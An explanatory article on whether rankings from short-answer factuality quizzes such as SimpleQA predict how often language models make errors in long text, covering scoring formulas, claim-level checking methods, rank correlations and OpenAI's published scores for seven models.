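# Do short-answer accuracy rankings predict how often language models make factual errors in long text?

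## How short answers and long answers are scored for truth

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. Developers and outside testers use two kinds of test to measure how often this happens. One is a quiz of several thousand questions, each with one short correct answer. The other takes a longer text written by the model, such as a biography or an explanation, splits it into single statements and checks each one. Quizzes are quick to run, easy to mark and produce a clear ranking. But they don't test the reports, summaries and explanations that people also ask these models to write, so the model that ranks first on a quiz may not make the fewest errors in longer text.

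Short-answer accuracy rankings can be expected to predict factual errors in long text, since a model writing from memory draws on the same stored facts in both cases. But *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked alone and inside longer, more complex queries, and found a systematic mismatch between the answers. A model can give Einstein's birth date correctly when a user asks for it and then get it wrong in an account of his life. This result concerns individual facts within one model, so it doesn't show whether models would rank differently on long text. If every model lost accuracy at about the same rate in longer writing, the model with the most accurate short answers would still be the most accurate in long text.

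### One question, one answer, three grades

SimpleQA, a widely used quiz of this kind, is a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI's own tests were closed-book, meaning the models answered from memory, without search or supplied documents.

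Question writers had to phrase each question so that it had only one correct answer, and that answer could not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was too vague because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, but asking "which city" leaves only one answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third person answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and the team found real faults in 2.8% of them, such as reputable sources that disagree. The team estimated that the whole set had an error rate of around 3%.

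SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could continue with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model errs on the questions people ordinarily ask. In the original tests, GPT-4o and every Claude model tested got fewer than 40% right, which suggests that the selection produced questions that are hard for models in general, not only for OpenAI's.

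A language model does the marking. It compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the response contains the full reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- *Not attempted*: the response does not give the full reference answer and does not contradict it either.

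A response can be graded incorrect even if it gives the right answer and hedges the wrong one. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, but a response that names him and adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. "I don't know", the usual form of abstention, counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

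### From three grades to an error figure

A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions and gives *c* = 40 correct answers and *i* = 30 incorrect ones, leaving *n* = 30 not attempted. Its error rate depends on what the tester divides the 30 incorrect answers by.

Dividing the 30 wrong answers by all 100 questions gives a short-form error share of 30%, which is how often a user who asks such a question gets a wrong answer. Dividing them by the 70 questions the model tried to answer gives an error rate when attempting of 43%, which is the figure to use when deciding whether to believe an answer the model has already given. Dividing them by the 60 questions the model did not get right gives 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports this last figure as the "hallucination rate" and includes partially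 correct answers in the denominator. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can look strange on its own. For example, a model that attempts every question and gets 99 out of 100 right has a rate of 100%.

| Score | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Short-form accuracy | c / (c + i + n) | 40% |
| Short-form error share | i / (c + i + n) | 30% |
| Error rate when attempting | i / (c + i) | 43% |
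| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | i / (i + n) | 50% |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 47% |
| Score with penalty p for a wrong answer | (c − p·i) / (c + i + n) | 10% at p = 1 |

Wei and colleagues propose the F-score as a single measure for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of short-form accuracy and the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, which are 40% and 57% for the invented model. They note as a weakness that a model gains on average by guessing whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The actual threshold is lower. One more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), or about half the current score. For the invented model the threshold is 23%, so it gains on average by guessing even when its chance of being right is one in four.

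Subtracting a penalty, p, for each wrong answer closes this gap, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary. At p = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and no model in the original SimpleQA tests did this. For their headline index, Jackson and colleagues multiply the score by 100 and set p = 1, so a model scores above zero if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

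Even with a fixed formula, the choice and quality of questions add some noise to the scores. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original set and found wrong reference answers, a heavy tilt towards dates, and 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and kept the three grades and the F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4%, with no change to the model, as they removed or repaired questions with conflicting sources and began to accept a range of values for numerical answers.

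Some researchers do not use "hallucination" to mean factual error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that conflicts with a model's training data or with the text it was given. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is factually wrong, because the Paris games have happened since, but it is not a hallucination under this definition. A published "hallucination rate" should therefore include its formula.

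### Checking a longer text claim by claim

No reference answer exists for an essay. The usual procedure has four steps: extract the claims, find evidence for each, judge each claim against the evidence, and combine the judgments into a score. Suppose that someone asks a model for a short life of Marta Ellingsen, an invented botanist, and gets this:

> Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1871. She studied in Copenhagen and published a survey of alpine mosses in 1904. Her generosity touched everyone who knew her.

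Extraction turns the three sentences into short statements that must each make sense alone, so "she" must become "Ellingsen" if the next step is a web search. In this example, the evidence is one encyclopedia article on Ellingsen.

| Claim | The article | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen was Norwegian | Norwegian | Supported |
| Ellingsen was a botanist | Botanist | Supported |
| Ellingsen's birthplace was Bergen | Bergen | Supported |
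| Ellingsen's birth year was 1871 | 1873 | Contradicted |
| Ellingsen studied in Copenhagen | Nothing on her education | No evidence |
| Ellingsen published a survey of alpine mosses | Lists the survey | Supported |
| The survey appeared in 1904 | 1904 | Supported |
| Ellingsen's generosity touched everyone who knew her | Nothing on her character | Opinion |

Excluding the opinion, seven claims remain, and five of them have support. The text's factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims, is 71%, and its claim-level error rate is 29%.

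Three methods from 2023 and 2024 established this way of scoring, but they differ at almost every step. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one rather than whether it is true. LongFact, a set of prompts published in 2024, extends the testing from biographies to 38 topics. SAFE, the checking procedure published with it, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims and discards irrelevant ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and keeps details of time and place attached to the event they describe.

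These choices can change a text's score even though its errors stay the same. FActScore extracts claims from every sentence, including the one about generosity, so Ellingsen's biography drops to five out of eight, or 62.5%. A VeriScore-style extractor would leave out the generosity but might treat "Ellingsen was born in Bergen in 1871" as a single claim, which is supported only if all of its parts are. That would leave four claims (her nationality and profession, her birth, her studies, her survey), two of them supported, for a score of 50%.

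Min and colleagues used such small units because 40% of sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so judging whole sentences would have lost much of the detail. They first had human annotators check biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They then built an automatic version that looks up Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether the information is supported. For each of the three systems they tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score, although which variant was best depended on the system. Automatic scoring was still expensive for Song and colleagues, who spent $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o responses with their method before they trained smaller models to do it.

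A claim scored as "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 extracted claims with search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. Contradictions were so rare that the team merged them with the undecided claims into one "unsupported" category. The sample drew on eight sets of prompts, one of them for fiction, so the 42% is probably too high for encyclopedic prose. But the problem also occurs in biographies. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and that Wikipedia did not support. They searched the rest of the web and found support for three.

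An incorrect SimpleQA answer contradicts a reference answer that two people agreed on, while an unsupported claim in an essay may be false, true but obscure, or too vague to check. A 30% error rate on SimpleQA and a 30% claim-level error rate in essays are therefore different quantities, and subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

### Why precision needs a partner

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. If the model in the example had stopped at "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist", it would have made two claims, both supported, and scored 100%. The longer text scores only 71%, although it contains five supported claims.

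FActScore averages precision over the biographies a model writes, leaving out those it declines to write, and doesn't account for how many facts each biography contains. Min and colleagues found in their 2023 tests that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 produced about 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined less often. They therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts with the score.

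F1@K, the measure that came with SAFE and that VeriScore adopted, builds the amount of information into the score. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response and *C* the number of extracted claims. The tester picks a target *K*, the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Then:

- precision P = S / C
- recall R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support

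At K = 10, the longer Ellingsen text has a precision of 71% and a recall of 50%, for an F1@10 of 59%. The one-sentence version has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 20%, for an F1@10 of 33%. The longer text therefore scores higher despite its lower precision. If the tester requires only two correct facts for full recall (K = 2), the short text scores higher, with 100% against 83%.

The score then depends heavily on K, which researchers must choose. For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across the responses of all the models they compared, which was 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 32 for LongFact. Adding wordier models to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores. Song and colleagues also concede that the measure favors longer outputs, and that it is debatable whether a longer response is always better.

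When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K). This has the same form as the SimpleQA F-score, 2c / (2c + 2i + n), which is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the questions attempted and the questions asked. Claims replace attempted answers, and K replaces the number of questions. The two scores differ in who chooses the questions. A quiz gives every model the same list, and each "I don't know" is recorded. In an essay, the model chooses which facts to attempt, so a fact it left out because it would have got it wrong looks the same as one it left out for lack of space.

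### What the SimpleQA team left open

Wei and colleagues write that a main limitation of their quiz is that it uses only short questions with one verifiable answer, and that whether short-answer ability correlates with the ability to write long, fact-filled responses "remains an open research question". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, repeats this caveat almost word for word.

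A year earlier, Min and colleagues found that precision fell steeply for rarer people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and noted that earlier studies had found the same pattern in short-answer quizzes. This is some reason to expect the two kinds of test to agree, since both get harder as the facts get more obscure. But Min and colleagues also found that claims late in a biography had markedly lower precision than claims near its beginning. They suggest this is because biographies tend to start with common facts like nationality and profession, and because an early error can lead to further ones. A quiz answer is too short for either effect to occur, and they concluded that short answers alone may not be an adequate test of factual precision.

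The SimpleQA paper raises two separate questions about long responses. The first, in its introduction, is whether training a model to do better on short questions also improves its longer writing. The second, in its closing discussion, is whether the two abilities correlate, which can be tested by scoring a set of finished models on both tasks and comparing the rankings. A strong correlation would not show that training on short questions improves long responses, because larger models may simply do better at both.

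## What it means for one ranking to predict another

The claim that a quiz "predicts" errors in long text can mean three different things:

- The quiz and the long-form test put models in the same order.
- Models with higher quiz scores have lower claim-level error rates on average.
- A model that answers a quiz question correctly also states that fact correctly in an essay.

A quiz and an essay test can rank models differently even if no model ever misstates in an essay a fact that it can answer correctly in a quiz. For example, suppose this is true of models A and B, and that A answers 60 of 100 quiz questions correctly while B answers 40. In an essay, each states 30 facts correctly, but A adds 20 wrong guesses and B adds 5. A then ranks higher on the quiz, but 40% of the claims in its essay are wrong, compared with 14% of B's.

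Two tests can also rank models in the same order when quiz accuracy makes almost no difference to the error rate. If quiz accuracy rises from 20% to 60% across five models while their claim-level error rate falls steadily from 10.4% to 10.0%, the orders match perfectly, but a 40-point difference in quiz accuracy corresponds to only a 0.4-point difference in error rate. Error rates may also fall with quiz accuracy on average across many models, even though in many individual pairs the model with the higher quiz score has the higher error rate. Choosing between two models requires knowing their order, but estimating how many errors to expect requires the size of the effect, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

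### Scoring the agreement between two orders

Here are five invented models with a score on each kind of test. The model with the lowest error rate ranks first on the long-form test.

| Model | Quiz accuracy | Quiz rank | Claim-level error rate | Long-form rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 45% | 2 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 38% | 3 | 11% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
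| D | 30% | 4 | 18% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 21% | 5 | 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses the difference, d, between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). If the squared differences for five models add up to 6, rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Five models make ten pairs, and the two tests rank eight of them in the same order and two, A against B and A against C, in the opposite order. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60.

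Rho squares the differences in rank, so one big fall lowers it more than several small swaps do. If A had swapped places with B, and D with E, there would still be two reversals and tau would still be 0.60, but rho would be 0.80.

If there are no ties, the chance that the better of two models scores higher on the quiz is (1 + tau) / 2. In this example it is 80%. A tau of 0 gives 50%, and a tau of 0.3 gives 65%. To handle ties, *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build tests, skips pairs that tie on the reference test and counts a tie on the new test as a miss. For rho, it gives tied models the average of the ranks they share.

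Spearman's rho can't be converted exactly into the share of pairs ranked correctly, and a high rho can make a ranking sound more reliable for choosing between models than it is. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 models on how well they forecast the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking correlated with the models' performance on real changes at a rho of 0.92, but the higher-ranked model was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, so choosing it would have been wrong about one time in nine.

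### How little a few models can show

Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. If the long-form order were unrelated to the quiz order, all 120 would be equally likely, and 14 of them would give a rho of 0.70 or more. A match at least as close as the one in the table would occur by chance 12% of the time. A two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, which raises the figure to 23%, far above the usual 5% cut-off.

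The cut-off falls as the number of models grows. The cut-offs below come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. A table from the University of Washington gives the same value for 7 models and slightly higher values for 13 (0.566) and 15 (0.525). The last column uses Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation that is rough for so few models.

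| Models | Smallest rho that passes a two-sided 5% test | 95% interval around a measured rho of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.79 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

Passing the significance test is weak evidence of useful prediction, since it only makes a complete lack of relationship unlikely. With 15 models, a rho of 0.70 passes easily, but the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which also compares 15 models, puts the standard error at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. It concludes that 15 models are enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. Comparisons of short and long factuality tests can include even fewer models. One set with both kinds of score has only seven, all from OpenAI.

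The result also depends on which models are compared. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, with data up to January 2024. They found that tau between two tests of chatbot quality ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports taus of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 between its ranking of five models and those of four other benchmarks, and rightly calls them descriptive. With five models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.2, which is the gap between each of these values and the next.

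Related models make a comparison look larger than it is. Developers release several sizes and versions of a model, which share much of their training and so tend to score similarly on each test. Suppose a comparison covers three versions of each of five models and finds a rho of 0.60, which passes the threshold for 15 models. If the versions behave almost identically, the evidence is closer to that of five models, for which only identical rankings would pass.

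### Noisy scores and bunched scores

A model that gets 40% of 1,000 questions right would score slightly differently on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The standard error of its score is about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two such models, tested on separate sets of questions, is about 2.2 points, so models two points apart could easily swap places on new questions. These figures assume simple random variation, and Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary by more.

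Noise tends to pull the measured correlation between two tests towards zero. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat of the same test. The measured correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a quiz has a reliability of 0.9 and a long-form test has a reliability of 0.6, the measured correlation would be about 0.73 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. The formula is for correlations between scores, but noise weakens rank correlations in much the same way. A low correlation can therefore result from an unreliable test rather than from a difference in what the two tests measure.

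In *RehearsalBench*, the rank correlation (rho) depended on which real changes were included. Resampling those changes, with the same 12 models, gave an interval for rho of 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowered rho from 0.92 to 0.73. The models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly equal scores on the real changes, so small differences were enough to reorder them.

Noise affects rankings most when scores are close together. If several weak models get between 3% and 6% of a 1,000-question quiz right, their standard errors are around 0.7 points and their order is largely luck. The same is true of strong models whose claim-level error rates fall between 1% and 3%, unless the test checks a very large number of claims. Scores that are close together near the top of the scale have the same effect. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared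 models' benchmark scores with how well they judged other models' responses. On the chat portion, every model scored 90–95%, and correlations with the benchmarks were relatively low.

### When the pool is too wide

Noise can hide a real relationship between two rankings, but a very mixed pool of models can make a useless relationship look strong. In an invented example, five large models all beat five small ones on both a short-answer quiz and a long-form test. The large models ranked first to fifth on the quiz rank 2nd, 5th, 3rd, 1st and 4th on the long-form test, and the small models follow the same pattern in places six to ten.

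| Models compared | Pairs | Reversals | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five large models | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The five small models | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Each large model against each small one | 25 | 0 | – | – |
| All ten models | 45 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The rho of 0.76 is above the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten models, and in 78% of all pairs, the model with higher short-answer accuracy also makes fewer factual errors in long text. Among the five large models, short-answer accuracy predicts the ranking no better than chance. Its success comes entirely from separating large models from small ones, which most people can do without a test.

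Perlitz and colleagues found that two benchmarks often agree well when ranking a wide range of models but poorly when ranking only the few at the top, and that the top three models are almost never the same across benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared a ranking from a large collection of benchmark questions with a reference ranking built from two public leaderboards. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.64 with weak models included and 0.24 without them.

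In a wide enough pool of models, even tests of different skills produce similar rankings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. A rank correlation of 0.7 between a factual quiz and a long-form test would therefore be unremarkable in a pool like this.

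Perlitz and colleagues suggest judging a benchmark's correlation with a reference by comparing it with other benchmarks' correlations with the same reference, instead of using a fixed threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 models with neighbouring ranks. The figure for groups of 5 is the relevant one for a reader choosing among leading models.

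### Convergent validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality and ability. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure what their makers intend. Tests of the same trait should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and should agree with each other more than with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests may agree only because they share a format.

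If a short-answer quiz and a long-form test both measure factual reliability, their rankings should agree more with each other than with the ranking from a mathematics test. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an easy way to forecast long-form errors, because a quiz that mainly reflects general ability can still predict them. But it would be wrong to say that such a quiz measures truthfulness, and its forecast might fail for a model that is more or less factually reliable than its general ability suggests.

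Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions from each. They labelled every benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which answer formatting distorted the ranking. They then calculated Spearman's rho for each pair of the remaining 48. To avoid treating models from the same family as independent, they resampled whole families when calculating confidence intervals.

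Benchmarks of the same capability correlated with each other. Leaving out summarisation, however, these correlations were no stronger, on average, than those between benchmarks of different capabilities, for both older and newer models. Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may drive performance across many tests, and that their analysis does not remove its effect. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly.

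In the same analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. This would matter for factuality, where a quiz and an essay differ in format by design, but the analysis covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Format and concept are also hard to separate, because all the tests that used a language model as judge were refusal tests, and only one refusal test used another format.

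Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) also suggest, in *BenchBrowser*, that format can change rankings. They ranked eight models on established benchmarks and then on questions about the same topics from other benchmarks. To allow for noise, they measured how much the ranking from a small sample of each benchmark differed from that benchmark's full ranking, and looked for disagreements larger than that. Some topics showed large disagreements, including reversals. When they read the questions, they found that one recurring cause was a change of format or marking, for example from short factual questions to open-ended prompts. However, they based this on reading examples and did not run an experiment that changed only the format.

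Neither study settles whether short-answer rankings predict errors in long text. Desai and colleagues included some tests of factual knowledge, including NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality. But the models answered TruthfulQA by choosing a letter and NaturalQuestions in as few words as possible. Desai's team dropped WikiFact, another short-answer factual test, because it ranked three models differently from an earlier study. It was one of four tests they dropped over formatting. The set did not include SimpleQA, and none of the 56 benchmarks checked a long text claim by claim.

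## Seven OpenAI models measured on both kinds of test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025, lists scores for seven OpenAI models on SimpleQA and on three sets of prompts that ask for long answers. OpenAI ran both kinds of test without web access.

The three older models are GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a long internal chain of thought before they reply. The other four belong to the GPT-5 family. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, o3 with gpt-5-thinking, and o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The smallest, gpt-5-thinking-nano, is also a reasoning model.

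### How OpenAI graded the long answers

One set of prompts, from FActScore, asks for biographies. The other two, from LongFact, ask about specific objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. OpenAI had o3 check the claims on the web in two steps, instead of using the checking methods from FActScore and LongFact.

First, o3 lists every claim in a response that is about the real world and relevant to the prompt. A repeated claim counts once. In the example that OpenAI gives o3, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama contains six claims.

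Another instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, together with the original prompt and response. It can run up to three web searches per claim and marks each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the claim-level error rate but doesn't say whether "unsure" counts as an error. If "unsure" doesn't count, the rates leave out many obscure claims that would be counted as unsupported under FActScore.

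A model without web access sometimes writes that no reliable information about a person is available. OpenAI tells the grader, o3, to ignore such statements, so a model can admit ignorance without raising its error rate. OpenAI reports no human check of this procedure, although people agreed 75% of the time with a similar grader it used on typical ChatGPT conversations.

### The scores

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error share | Error rate, FActScore prompts | Error rate, LongFact objects | Error rate, LongFact concepts |
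|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 24.2% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 37.7% | 9.6% | 2.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

In the card, OpenAI calls the SimpleQA error share the "hallucination rate" but doesn't give its formula. OpenAI's later post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows that the denominator is all questions asked. It splits o4-mini's results into 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% declined.

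The long-form rates come from the labels on a bar chart. They fit OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets, since o3's rates are 6.5, 5.6 and 5.4 times as high. Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025), as quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, gives the same LongFact object rates for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o.

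Two models can have almost the same SimpleQA accuracy and very different error rates in long text. gpt-5-thinking and o3 are one point apart on SimpleQA, but o3's error rate in biographies is more than six times as high. gpt-5-thinking-mini answers only 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking, yet both have an error rate of 3.7% in biographies.

OpenAI says it focused especially on reducing GPT-5's errors when the model reasons about open-ended factual prompts. This may explain why gpt-5-thinking did so much better than o3 on biographies while its quiz accuracy barely changed. If so, a developer can make a model's long answers much more reliable without raising its rank on SimpleQA accuracy.

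### How closely the rankings match

The models differ most on the biography prompts, where error rates range from 3.7% to 37.7%. The Spearman correlation between the seven models' rankings on SimpleQA accuracy and on biography errors is about 0.16, calculated from OpenAI's rounded percentages. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, one pair ties on biographies. In the other 20, the model with higher SimpleQA accuracy has the lower biography error rate 11 times, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

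Seven of the nine reversals involve o3 or gpt-5-thinking-mini. o3 makes far more errors in biographies than expected from its quiz rank, and gpt-5-thinking-mini makes far fewer. Without these two models, rho would be 0.80, but nothing suggests their scores are faulty, so there is no good reason to leave them out.

Average error rates don't show a clear relationship either. The four models with more than 40% quiz accuracy have an average error rate of 10.1% in biographies, compared with 16.4% for the other three. Without o4-mini, however, the second average falls to 5.8%, lower than that of the group with higher quiz accuracy.

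Other ways of scoring SimpleQA give different correlations. In the table below, a positive number means that models with better SimpleQA scores tend to make fewer errors in long text.

| SimpleQA score used for the ranking | Rho, FActScore prompts | Rho, LongFact objects | Rho, LongFact concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Error share | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Error rate when attempting | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.11 |

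Error share matches the biography ranking better than accuracy does, partly because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions and error share doesn't count those as errors. But error share has zero correlation with the ranking on LongFact objects. None of the three quiz scores predicts the order well on all three sets of prompts.

None of these values is close to 0.79, the threshold for statistical significance with seven models. The approximate 95% interval is −0.67 to 0.82 for the rho of 0.16, and −0.36 to 0.92 for the rho of 0.54. These scores therefore neither rule out a strong relationship between quiz accuracy and errors in biographies nor establish that error share is the better predictor.

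Small changes to the comparison, such as leaving out one model or using a different version of it, also affect rho. Leaving out gpt-5-thinking lowers the rho for accuracy and biographies from 0.16 to −0.20, while leaving out gpt-5-thinking-mini raises it to 0.49. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports a SimpleQA accuracy of 20% for o4-mini, four points lower than the August figure. With the April figure, o4-mini would fall below gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA and rho would rise to 0.36.

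All seven models also come from one company, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would. OpenAI's next update, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, does not extend the comparison. It measures hallucinations in a new October 2025 version of GPT-5 with SimpleQA and refers readers to the original card for the newer tests.

The LongFact results are weaker evidence than the biography results because most of the error rates are close to zero. The negative correlation on concepts depends heavily on differences between five models with error rates from 0.8% to 1.1%. The models o3 and o4-mini have the highest error rates on all three sets, which is a clearer result.

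OpenAI doesn't publish the number of claims behind each rate, either with the results or in the appendix with the grading instructions, so readers can't calculate margins of error. For example, gpt-5-main has a higher error rate than GPT-4o in biographies, 6.9% against 5.6%. If o3 had checked 1,000 claims from each model, that gap would be about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 5,000 claims each, it would be about 2.7. Both figures are too high, because errors often cluster within a biography.

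### o3 against GPT-4o

The reversal between o3 and GPT-4o is much harder to dismiss, because o3 does better on all three SimpleQA scores but worse on all three sets of long answers.

| | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 54% | 44% |
| SimpleQA error share | 46% | 52% |
| SimpleQA error rate when attempting | 46% | 54% |
| Error rate, FActScore prompts | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| Error rate, LongFact objects | 7.9% | 1.1% |
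| Error rate, LongFact concepts | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Someone who chose o3 for its quiz score would have got a model whose claims in long answers were wrong four to seven times as often. Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences. The 10-point gap on the quiz, which has more than 4,000 questions, is about nine standard errors. The gap in biographies would be almost four standard errors even if o3 had checked only 100 independent claims from each model.

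Declined questions can't explain the reversal either. GPT-4o declined only about 4% of the quiz, and if it had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been 48%, still below o3's. The choice of questions may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because the models used to screen out easy questions for SimpleQA were mostly versions of GPT-4. That could account for some of o3's lead on the quiz, but not for o3's much higher error rate in biographies.

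Another possible problem is that o3 graded its own answers. If it was too lenient with itself, perhaps because it judged its own mistakes plausible, its real error rate is higher than the measured one, and correcting for this would make the reversal larger. Self-grading could explain the reversal only if o3 was unusually harsh on its own writing, or better at finding errors there than in GPT-4o's.

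The number of claims a model makes is a more promising explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI compared o3 with o1, an earlier reasoning model, and observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. The effect was small on SimpleQA but larger on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, where o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%) but also about twice as many wrong ones (33% against 16%).

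Making more claims raises a model's error rate only if the extra claims are less reliable than the rest. Suppose GPT-4o writes a biography with 40 claims and gets 5.6% of them wrong, or about two. If o3 made the same 40 claims and added 29 riskier ones, half of them wrong, its error rate would be about 24%, even though it knew just as much as GPT-4o and had only included more guesses. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to test this explanation without the claim counts.

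Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show a similar reversal, and some information about their claim counts is available. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the non-reasoning model V3 answered 24.9%, although V3 scored higher on a Chinese version of the quiz. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to check both models' long answers on six sets of prompts. R1 had lower factual precision on every set, averaging 44.7% against V3's 55.0%.

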